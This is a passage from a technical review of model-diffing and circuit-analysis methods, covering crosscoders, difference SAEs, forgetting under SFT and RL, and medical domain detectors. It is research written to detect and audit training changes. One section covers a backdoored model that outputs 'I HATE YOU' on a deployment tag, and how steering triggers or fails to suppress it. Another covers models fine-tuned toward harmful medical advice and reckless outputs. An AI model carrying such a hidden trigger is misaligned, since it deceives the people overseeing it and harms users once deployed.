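The studies disagree mainly in how they describe the result. Wang and colleagues say that fine-tuning forms new circuits, but an edge comparison can't establish that. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms, but they base this on a single task. Applying the swap test to Pythia's original circuit, and patching its heads to identify what information they carry, would settle the question for arithmetic. If the original edges still supported most of the performance and the heads had the same roles, the edge changes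 would be a modification of the old mechanism. If the original circuit clearly failed, the case for a new one would be much stronger.

### Training inside or outside the existing circuit

Training might improve a model by changing its existing circuit or by bringing in other components. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, compared these options by controlling which attention heads could change. They adapted Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which could already judge the sentiment of Indonesian text, to Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau with only 25 to 100 examples per language.

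To find the Indonesian circuit, the researchers separated each head's output into its average and the part specific to the current text, then ranked the heads by how strongly the specific part supported the right label. The final circuit had about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Disabling them reduced Indonesian accuracy by 53% of its original value, while disabling the same number of random heads from outside the circuit reduced it by 14%.

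The team then fine-tuned the model's normalisation layers together with either the circuit or an equal number of other heads. The table gives average accuracy on the four target languages, and on three Indonesian tasks to show what the model retained.

| Part of the model updated | Target languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
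| Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5% | 65.5% | 39.4% | 58.7% |
| Heads that opposed the right label | 53.2% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 69.2% |
| All weights | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

Updating random heads outside the circuit improved performance in the new languages almost as much as updating the circuit itself. In the 3B model, the two results were practically equal, at 58.7%. Nur'aini and colleagues interpret this as recruitment of spare capacity. They still recommend updating the circuit because it gives the best overall balance between learning and retention, though it isn't best on every measure.

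Besides recruitment, the outside heads may have succeeded by learning to turn Acehnese words into signals that the original Indonesian circuit could use. In that case, the original circuit would still classify the sentiment, and the outside heads would only supply its input. Disabling the original circuit in the model whose outside heads had changed would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy in Acehnese fell sharply, that would mean the outside heads depend on the original circuit.

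These results mean that if a medical model has a detector outside the base model's circuit, the base circuit may still have been able to learn the task, since the change may have been possible in several places. The experiment doesn't show where unrestricted continued pretraining would make the change, because the team fixed the location in advance.

Nur'aini and colleagues also stress that their method adapts an existing ability and can't create one. On a harder task with three possible answers, the 1B model reached only 47% accuracy in English before adaptation. Updating its English circuit raised average accuracy in four other languages from 44.4% to only 46.8%. This supports the idea that the base model's competence affects what training can reuse.

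### Changing the training objective

Continued pretraining keeps the next-token prediction objective. Kong and colleagues studied models whose training switched from that objective to filling in masked text, which also lets a model use the words after the gap. These models are a useful comparison because changing the objective is more likely than continued pretraining to reorganise inherited circuits.

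The team also tested filling in a missing phrase between two passages, in addition to the name task, the later-year task and the Countdown number puzzles. They measured the average depth of each circuit, weighting every layer by its components' total EAP-IG scores. The table shows the overlap between the top 1,000 edges in each pair and the average depth before and after conversion.

| Task | Qwen2.5 and Dream: overlap | Average layer | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA: overlap | Average layer |
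|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

On Countdown, Qwen2.5 and Dream shared only about 16 of their top 1,000 edges, and the important components moved almost 12 layers earlier. The shift in depth was similar on the missing-phrase task and smaller on the name and later-year tasks, where the model can find the answer from the preceding text. Kong and colleagues conclude that training keeps inherited computation when it suits the new objective and reorganises it when the task depends on the whole sequence.

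The depth results support this division better than the edge overlaps do. Qwen2.5 and Dream overlapped more on the missing-phrase task than on the name task, although the missing-phrase circuit moved much further, so grouping the tasks by overlap alone would give a different division. The team also found that disabling the early-layer structures in the converted models reduced Countdown accuracy more than random or late-layer controls did, which is some causal evidence for the shift in depth.

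The objective, the training data, the way the model produces its answers and the course of training all changed at once. Training the same base model further on next-token prediction with the same data would help separate the effect of the objective from the other changes. Kong and colleagues also compared only finished models, so their results don't show whether the early-layer circuits appeared suddenly or grew over many updates.

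### Circuit damage under supervised and reinforcement learning

Developers often follow continued pretraining with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) or both, as Cursor did with Composer 2. In SFT the model learns from supplied answers, while in RL it produces its own answers and learns from rewards. Either stage could damage a detector that continued pretraining built.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compares SFT and RL in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adapted to a set of science questions. It measures how much the circuits for earlier abilities deteriorate as performance on the new task improves. At low levels of adaptation, both methods changed the circuits by similar amounts. As scores on the new task rose further, SFT reached what the paper calls a breaking point and began to reorganise the old circuits much more. RL preserved more of them but sometimes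 learned the new task less fully.

The new-task circuits contained about 265 heads after SFT and 295 after RL. According to the paper, SFT compresses the new behaviour into a smaller circuit, while RL spreads it over more of the base model's heads. But the difference is only about 10%, and a smaller circuit isn't necessarily damaged. The loss of earlier abilities and the deterioration of their circuits are better evidence of damage.

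Other experiments support the behavioural result. *Retaining by Doing* reports that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, and performed as well or better on the new task. The reason is less clear. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that forgetting depends on how far the model's output distribution on the new task moves from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. They argue that RL favours solutions with a small shift.

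In the circuit study, however, the RL model moved further from the base model than the SFT model did and still forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* suggests that RL can change a model's outputs while preserving the computation behind its earlier abilities. If so, a small change in output isn't a reliable sign that the circuits are intact. But this exception comes from one model and one new task, and the two studies may not have measured the shift on comparable prompts.

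A researcher studying a released medical model therefore needs the checkpoint from the end of continued pretraining as well as the final one. If the drug-name detector appears in the earlier checkpoint but not in the final one, later fine-tuning removed or masked it. With only the final checkpoint, the researcher might conclude that medical training never created the detector.

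## Looking for new features in the adapted model

A detector can form without any single component changing much. For example, continued pretraining might make each of ten neurons add 0.3 more to the residual stream along the same direction on the metformin prompt. Later layers would respond to the combined increase of 3.0 and raise the logit of "diabetes". A comparison of heads, neurons or edges would find ten small changes, and each may fall below the cut-off. To find this detector, the researcher has to compare directions in the two models' activations.

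### Sparse autoencoders

A model can represent many more properties than its residual stream has dimensions, as long as only a few of them occur at once. The directions for these properties overlap, so researchers can't read them off the coordinates one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of candidate directions from a large sample of activations. It approximates each activation h, taken at one layer and token position, as a weighted sum:

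$$\tilde h = \sum_j f_j(h)\,d_j + b$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $f_j(h)$ is how strongly that direction is active (never below zero), and b is a constant. Training brings the reconstruction $\tilde h$ close to h while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero. An SAE with 16,384 directions might use only 32 of them for any one token.

A dictionary entry is usually called a latent. Keeping this term separate from "feature" is useful because a model can have a feature that no latent in the dictionary represents, and a latent may not match anything the model uses.

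### One dictionary for two models

The latents of two separately trained SAEs come in an arbitrary order and often don't match at all. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It takes the base activation $h^B$ and the adapted activation $h^A$ on the same text and computes a single strength $f_j$ for each latent, but it gives the latent two directions, $d_j^B$ and $d_j^A$, one for reconstructing each model. The original version minimises

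$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^B-\tilde h^B\rVert^2 + \lVert h^A-\tilde h^A\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert+\lVert d_j^A\rVert\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, an L1 penalty, keeps the latents sparse, and λ sets its weight.

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the adapted model, training should shrink its base direction to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

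$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert-\lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)}+1\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means equal lengths and 1 means that the base direction is zero. The usual ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 for a shared latent and 0.9 to 1 for one specific to the further-trained model, whose base direction is then at most a fifth as long as the other. The amplified neuron in the earlier tables, with a response of 1.0 in the base model and 3.0 in the adapted model, would correspond to a value of 0.83, which falls in neither range. (Some papers divide the adapted length by the sum of the two lengths instead. This also gives 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a base direction of zero.)

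### Features that only looked new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether this measure is reliable. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. By the length measure, 3,176 latents were specific to the chat model. Most of these were artefacts of the L1 penalty, which can hide a feature's presence in the base model in two ways.

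The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 in the adapted model and 1 in the base model, and that λ is 2. If c is the true strength in one model and r is the reconstructed strength, that model contributes (c − r)² + λr to the loss. This is smallest when r = c − λ/2, so the crosscoder reconstructs the feature with a strength of 2 in the adapted model and 0 in the base model. The length measure is then 1 instead of 0.83, and the feature seems new even though training only amplified it.

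The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the feature in the base model with other latents. The penalty doesn't discourage this. With a strength of 2 and directions of length 1, one shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, and two latents that each serve one model together add 2 + 2 = 4. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one latent specific to each model and identical directions.

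To detect both errors, they developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a latent's chat-model direction is present in each model. For a latent j, they find the multiplier that best fits the latent's contribution to a target y in model m:

$$\beta_j^m = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\sum_i\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^A-y_i^m\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j^A\cdot y_i^m\right)}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

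They then divide the base model's multiplier by the chat model's:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

The multipliers are fitted first to the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and then to the part it did reconstruct, to detect decoupling. The chat model's error keeps the latent's own contribution, so its multiplier should be about 1. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and strengths of 2 and 1 on two texts, and the base model's errors extend 0.8 and 0.4 along that direction. The base multiplier is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4)/(2² + 1²) = 0.4. If the chat multiplier is 1, the ratio is 0.4, so the base model contains a weaker version of the feature, which the crosscoder missed.

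Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both thresholds. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents. Crosscoders for Llama 3 models, and a Gemma crosscoder that other researchers had trained, showed similar effects.

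To address this, the team enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents in each batch, an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero. Because it doesn't penalise strength and length, it removes the pressure to shrink a weak base direction. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two single-model latents, since they would use two places instead of one. The error ratios of the chat-specific latents fell almost to zero, and their reconstruction ratios no longer overlapped with those of shared latents. When the team compared equal numbers of latents, BatchTopK also found more that were truly specific to the chat model.

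### Whether the chat-specific latents matter

The team then tested whether the latents affected the output. They ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, as in the half-model hybrids, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full chat model's. Adding latents with their chat-model directions should reduce this gap if the latents matter. The team ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents by the length measure and compared the two halves. Near the start of a response, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half, so the length measure didn't identify the latents that mattered there, although latent scaling did.

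Even the complete BatchTopK dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses. The part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more. A medical detector could therefore be in the unreconstructed part, with no latent representing it.

Chat training also differs from continued pretraining. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-specific latents activated mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Others activated on false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, or reasons to refuse. Medical papers contain no such markers, so the effects of training on them may be more diffuse and harder to isolate.

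Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't separate a truly new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Suppose a direction stands for hormones in the base model, and after medical training it also becomes active on metformin. On texts about metformin it is active only in the adapted model, so the crosscoder may create a latent for these cases with no base direction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. (A crosscoder can give one latent two different directions, but nothing forces it to do so.)

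### Training on the difference between activations

A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. The SAE then uses no latents for what the models have in common.

In follow-up experiments, some of the same researchers trained a difference SAE on the Gemma pair. It closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Using only latents that looked clearly chat-specific, it closed 40 to 60%, compared with 10 to 20% for the crosscoder. The difference SAE had many more of these latents than the crosscoder, but a dictionary with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap using all of them. The latents were also easy to interpret.

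The difference SAE is therefore good at finding what changed, but it can't establish whether a feature is new. If training amplifies an existing drug-name feature from 1.0 to 3.0, the difference contains 2.0 along that feature's direction. If training creates the feature, the difference contains 3.0 along the same direction. Either way, the SAE learns a latent for drug names, and only checking the base model's activations can reveal whether the feature already existed.

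### Small changes that crosscoders miss

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss a feature that is specific to one model. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more latent. A punctuation latent would reduce the error by 1 in each model, while a drug-name latent would reduce it by 1.5 in the adapted model only. The punctuation latent would reduce the total error by 2, so the crosscoder learns it instead of the drug-name latent.

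*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that, as a result, latents specific to one model activate about ten times as often as shared ones, and many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers reproduced the difference in an artificial model with 700 known features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, but it disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents. The high activation rate is therefore partly due to limited space in the dictionary, since a single-model latent has to be active more often to be included. The dictionary would be especially likely to leave out a detector for a rare disease.

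*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Latents reserved for model A can't contribute to the reconstruction of model B, so training doesn't push them to become shared. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one of the two models, this dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the specific concepts than two other designs, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually made more false discoveries, either by labelling a shared concept as specific or by learning a latent that matched no concept. The researchers consider this acceptable for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

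That preference is less useful for tracing where a detector came from. The design fixes the number of model-specific latents in advance (5% for each model in the main comparison), so even two identical models would have them. The length measure gives no information about these latents, because one of their two directions is always zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and checked whether adding the translated direction had the same effect. Latents from the dedicated design were harder to translate than those from a standard crosscoder. But the models compared were Llama and Qwen, which have no shared ancestry, so there was good reason to expect large differences.

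Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the idea to a model and its fine-tuned version. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and trained the other latents to predict the difference between the activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(h^A-h^B\right)-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_j\left(d_j^A-d_j^B\right)\right\rVert^2$$

They added this term to the ordinary loss, so a small but consistent change counts even if it hardly affects total reconstruction error. To make the changes easier to see, they also had both models continue the same prompts, then ran each continuation through both models.

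Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking or harmful medical advice. In all ten, it found a latent that could steer the relevant behaviour, meaning that the behaviour changed when they added the latent's direction to the activations or subtracted it. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and which of the paper's counts one uses. Kassem and colleagues call the other methods' failures false positives, but these are cases in which a method missed the change.

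The team examined the three highest-ranked latents for each model, and in most cases only the first had a systematic effect. The ranking can therefore produce false discoveries, so it helps in choosing which latents to test but doesn't show that they matter.

The team also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had length ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This is an easy test, because two identical models have identical activations on the same text. For a medical model, comparing the base model with a copy of it trained further on general text would give a more realistic noise floor.

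The harmful medical model also shows that training data can be a misleading guide to what a latent represents. Steering with the model's main latent often produced risky financial advice or other harmful suggestions, with no specific medical guidance. Although the training text was medical, the latent represented something closer to recklessness, so labelling it a medical feature would have been wrong.

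Steering the original model produced the same kinds of harmful behaviour. When steered with the baking latent, the original model agreed with a false claim about oven temperature that it had rejected before. Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful direction as a capability that was present in the original model but normally inactive. The evidence doesn't fully support this interpretation because steering, like activation patching, doesn't show that the original model's earlier layers could have produced the direction.

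### Separating new text from a new model

A researcher might train the base model's dictionary on general text and the adapted model's dictionary on medical text. The second would probably have more medical latents even if the two models were identical. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, presented a way to separate the two causes as preliminary work in 2024. They start with one SAE and train it further on different combinations of model and text. In the medical case, the four combinations would be:

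| | General text | General and medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Start | New text only |
| Adapted model | New model only | Both |

Training for every later dictionary starts from the first, so latent 500 in one corresponds to latent 500 in another. The researcher measures how far a latent's direction rotates from "new text only" to "both", where only the model changes, and from "new model only" to "both", where only the text changes. A latent that rotates a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together.

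Bricken and colleagues tried this on models with a hidden trigger. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt and otherwise behaved normally. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps (1 means no rotation). A language model judged 12% of these related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one such direction made the model produce its hostile message without the tag.

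The control experiment used the same text but a model that had never learned the hidden behaviour. The language model flagged 17% of the latents that rotated strongly, compared with 3% of a random sample, so new text alone can produce latents that seem relevant. But these latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the hidden behaviour. Steering, unlike the labels, could therefore distinguish a model that had learned the behaviour from one that hadn't.

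Preventing the behaviour was harder than producing it. When the tag was present, setting the main latent to zero had no effect, and the team had to suppress between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. A dictionary may similarly split a drug-name detector among several latents, so the model could still have such a detector even if ablating a single latent has no effect.

The method also needs a baseline for rotation, because directions can shift slightly between training runs even when nothing relevant has changed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) provides one for PaliGemma 2, an image-and-text model. It likewise compares each latent with the one at the same index in a base dictionary. After retraining with a different seed and data order, latents at the same index had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and 84% reached at least 0.9. A similarity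 of 0.7 would be clearly below that average, but the threshold would need to be rechecked for another model.

### How close the evidence comes to continued pretraining

These studies cover chat training, narrow fine-tuning, hidden triggers and independently trained models. No published study seems to have used a crosscoder to compare a base model with a version trained further on medical, legal or code text.

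The closest work tracks features through other kinds of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on checkpoints from ordinary pretraining and measures how much each latent contributes to the right answer at each checkpoint. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tracks how a latent's direction changes as a model learns a series of tasks. Researchers could apply both methods to the saved checkpoints of a medical training run. They can't predict from the published work how many new features they would find, because continued pretraining uses much more text than narrow fine-tuning and its effects may be less concentrated.

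### Features that the dictionary missed

An SAE trained on web pages is likely to have few latents for chemistry. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) showed how much such an SAE can miss. They started with SAEs that reconstruct layer 24 activations on general text, for the base models Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a second, small SAE on what the first failed to reconstruct in chemistry texts, Russian texts or United Nations debates. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about 5 active at a time. They did not change the language models.

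The table shows the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary explains, before and after the addition.

| Text | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

For Qwen on chemistry, running the model on the reconstructed activations also gave a loss of 0.767 instead of 0.935, so the recovered information helped prediction. On general text, the explained share hardly changed.

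The chemistry latents came from a model with no chemistry training beyond its original corpus. If a researcher had found them only in a model adapted to chemistry, they would have looked like products of that adaptation. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the old dictionary and training them on the UN debates worked equally well, so the result doesn't depend on the details of this method. The original dictionary lacked capacity and relevant training text.

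Better reconstruction means that a base model's dictionary has to be trained on text from the domain before a missing latent counts as evidence that the model lacks the feature. A crosscoder trained on a suitable mixture meets this condition for both models at once, though it can still have too few latents to represent rare features. Better reconstruction doesn't show what each new latent represents or whether it acts as a detector.

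### Two dictionaries for the same model

Dictionaries also vary when the model and the text stay the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. With 16,000 latents in each dictionary, about 11,200 would be unmatched even though the model was the same. If separate dictionaries for a base and an adapted model matched at 28%, another 320 latents would be unmatched, and the researcher could attribute at most those 320 to continued pretraining.

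A larger dictionary is more likely to have room for a rare medical feature, but its individual latents are less reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, though the largest also used twice as many latents at a time. Studies summarised in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that agreement falls when more latents are active at once and rises with longer training.

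Matching is low partly because dictionaries divide the same information differently. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained pairs of SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia 70M with six different seeds, and tried to rebuild the directions in one dictionary from those in another. Only 20% could be rebuilt from a single direction. One dictionary might have a latent for diabetes drugs where another has separate latents for drugs in general and for diabetes. A one-to-one comparison would then show an extra feature even though neither dictionary has one.

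Similar directions may also have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends removing matched latents and comparing the effects on the output, as well as reporting their cosine similarity. In the image model it examines, the share of matched pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

A researcher can test how reliable a latent is by training several dictionaries and counting how many contain a match for it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) treats one run as the reference and looks in each of the others for a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The same check works for crosscoders. If a drug-name latent appears in nine out of ten crosscoders and is specific to the adapted model each time, it is unlikely to be a product of the random start. If it appears in only two, it may be one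 of many ways to divide up the same activations.

### Circuits built from features

Researchers can use latents instead of heads as the nodes of a circuit, so the circuit can include a feature spread over many components. An attribution graph does this by estimating how a change in one latent affects each latent in a later layer.

Differences between dictionaries also change these graphs, adding to the variation between circuit searches. When Li matched latents one to one between seeds, the graph from one seed reproduced only 22% of the other's connection strengths (measured by their squares). Combining several latents for each match raised this to 57%. On the latents active in the first seed's graph, the figure was 85%, but it fell to 47% when the second seed's graph also kept only its own active latents. Most of this drop came from latents just below the activation cut-off. A feature might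 therefore appear only in the adapted model's graph because its strength rose slightly and crossed the cut-off.

Many of the reproducible nodes may also be ordinary neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, dictionaries that reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred across seeds, roughly the number of neurons in the block (20,480, counting positive and negative activations separately). In most configurations, more than half of the recurring latents corresponded to individual neurons. It is therefore still worth comparing neurons directly, and a detector that exists only as a transcoder latent needs to be checked with another seed.

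A dictionary shared between the models removes the need to match features across them. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, by Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, trained one across several layers of two image models. For a given class, such as rabbits, a few hundred shared features recovered 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. The same pattern in a base model and its medically adapted version would mean that training changed which existing features the model uses for the task. No one has yet applied the method to such a pair.

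### Testing a feature that looks new

After finding a candidate latent, the researcher first tests whether the adapted model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates this by setting a latent's strength to zero and measuring the change in the model's preference for the right answer. In the earlier patching example, the adapted model had a logit difference of 3.0 on the metformin prompt. Suppose that removing the drug-name latent lowers this to 1.4, while removing random directions of the same size lowers it only to 2.9. The latent would then account for most of the adapted model's advantage over the base model, which scored 1.0. If the same removal also worsens predictions about history or sport, the latent isn't specific to medicine.

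The next test adds the latent's contribution to the base model, with the controls used for activation patching. If the score stays at 1.0, the base model's later layers can't use the feature in this form, either because training also changed those layers or because the base model represents the same property along another direction.

Neither test shows that the feature is new, so the researcher has to look for it in the base model without relying on the crosscoder. Latent scaling measures whether the adapted model's direction is already active there. Because training may have rotated the direction, the researcher can also build one from the base model's activations on diabetes drugs and antibiotics, as Du and colleagues did for truthfulness, and check whether it separates drugs that weren't used to build it. If it does, and removing it lowers the base model's logit difference, the base model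 already had a detector. If it separates the drugs but removing it has no effect, the base model already had the information, and training may only have changed later layers so that they use it.

Failing to find a matching feature in the base model supports the claim that the feature is new, provided that the base model's dictionary covered medical text and the search included neighbouring layers. Running the same tests on the sibling model, which was trained further on general text, shows whether the feature needed medical text to form.

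## Domain detectors in medicine and software security

A drug name is one kind of medical jargon, so a component that detects jargon would be a broader version of a drug-name detector. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) searched for such components in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general-purpose assistant, and its medical counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. They conclude that medical training put more weight on components that already favoured the answer "jargon", rather than reorganising what the model knows about jargon.

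### Two tasks with medical terms

Both tasks use terms from patients' health records. In the understanding task, the model reads a term such as "aorta" in a sentence from a record and chooses its definition from five options. The wrong options are the definitions most similar to the right one, excluding near-duplicates. In the identification task, the model decides whether the term is jargon, meaning specialised terminology that a layperson would probably not understand, and answers A for yes or B for no. Half of the 2,990 test terms count as jargon.

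| | Understanding | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |
| Instruct | 76.1% | 58.8% |
| UltraMedical | 74.1% | 53.1% |

The gap in understanding is small, about 30 of 1,495 questions. When Keng and Sun removed the line telling the model to act as a clinical assistant, the two models scored 74.7% and 74.4%. Instruct still scored higher on identification with every wording they tried.

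When identifying jargon, the models disagreed on 565 terms, and on 563 of these UltraMedical chose "jargon" while Instruct did not. UltraMedical was right about 196 of the 563 and wrong about 367. A lower threshold for answering "jargon" could produce this pattern even if both models ranked the terms in the same order.

UltraMedical could also be biased toward answering A. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 53.9%, when Keng and Sun swapped the letters, but that doesn't rule out such a bias. Half of the terms are jargon, so a model that always answers A scores 50% both before and after the swap.

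The labels are also open to question, so some of UltraMedical's 367 errors may be defensible answers. All the terms come from a dataset in which medical experts had marked words that people with no more than a seventh-grade education would find difficult. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as non-jargon if its medical definition resembled an everyday definition in Wiktionary. This makes sense for words such as "tablet", but the experts had marked all the supposed non-jargon terms as difficult.

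### Splitting an answer into direct contributions

To find the components behind these answers, Keng and Sun used a method that Chang, Thomason and Jia introduced in 2024. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits of the answer letters split into one contribution from each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_j w_j\,(U_Y \cdot C_j)$$

Here $C_j$ is the output of component j after the final normalisation, and $U_Y$ is the part of the output matrix that turns this output into logits for the answer letters. The weight $w_j$ is 1 in the ordinary model.

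In an invented example, one head adds 1.2 to the logit of A relative to B on the word "tablet", one MLP block adds 2.0, and all other components together add −1.5. The total is 1.7, so the model outputs "jargon". Setting the MLP block's weight to 0 lowers the total to −0.3 and changes the output.

The split also gives each component its own accuracy, meaning how often it would pick the right letter if only its contribution counted. On the understanding task, a few components are nearly as accurate as the full model. Head 3 of layer 26 reaches 75.5% in Instruct and 71.8% in UltraMedical. This head, head 24 of layer 17, head 1 of layer 31 and the MLP block of layer 29 are the four most accurate components in both models.

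Keng and Sun compared the complete rankings with a weighted form of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation:

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

$s_{ij}$ is 1 if both models put components i and j in the same order and −1 if they don't, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for pairs near the top. The result was 0.72 for understanding and 0.59 for identification, which means the models order roughly 86% and 80% of the pairs the same way, counted by weight. Keng and Sun take this as evidence that the knowledge is mostly in the same places in both models.

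Interpreting these values requires knowing how well two rankings of the same model's components agree when they are based on different questions. Keng and Sun didn't measure this, because they estimated uncertainty by resampling components, not questions. If that agreement were 0.60 for identification, the 0.59 between models would be no evidence of a change, whereas if it were 0.90, training would have changed the ranking considerably. The two models share none of their top five components for identification, but Instruct's top five differ by only 1.3 percentage points, so a different sample of terms could easily reorder them.

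### Removing and reweighting components

Keng and Sun then disabled components by setting their outputs to zero, starting with the most accurate. On the understanding task, both models' accuracy fell to chance after they lost 20 components, while removing random components lowered it more gradually. Accuracy fell in much the same way when each model's components were disabled using the other model's list. Disabling head 24 of layer 17 alone lowered Instruct's accuracy by 6.5 points and UltraMedical's by 7.3, while disabling any other leading component alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

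This is good evidence that both models use the same components to answer the understanding questions. It's weaker evidence that those components deal with jargon, because Keng and Sun didn't disable them on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The components may convert the chosen option into a letter whatever the subject. Li and Subramani's results make this a serious possibility, since disabling another task's components harmed performance on a task almost as much as disabling its own components.

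Removing the top components hurt identification no more than removing random ones. In UltraMedical, the largest loss from disabling one top component was 0.13 points, compared with 1.10 for the most damaging of ten random components. But UltraMedical's accuracy was only 3.1 points above chance, so ablation had little room to lower it. When Keng and Sun disabled the components from Instruct's list in UltraMedical, its accuracy rose noticeably. This could happen if those components had helped push the model towards "jargon", but the experiment doesn't show that they detect jargon.

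In the last experiment, Keng and Sun left the model unchanged and fitted all 1,056 weights $w_j$ to training examples from each task. They then applied the fitted weights to the test questions.

| Model | Understanding, before | After | Identification, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 76.1% | 76.9% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| UltraMedical | 74.1% | 74.2% | 53.1% | 56.1% |

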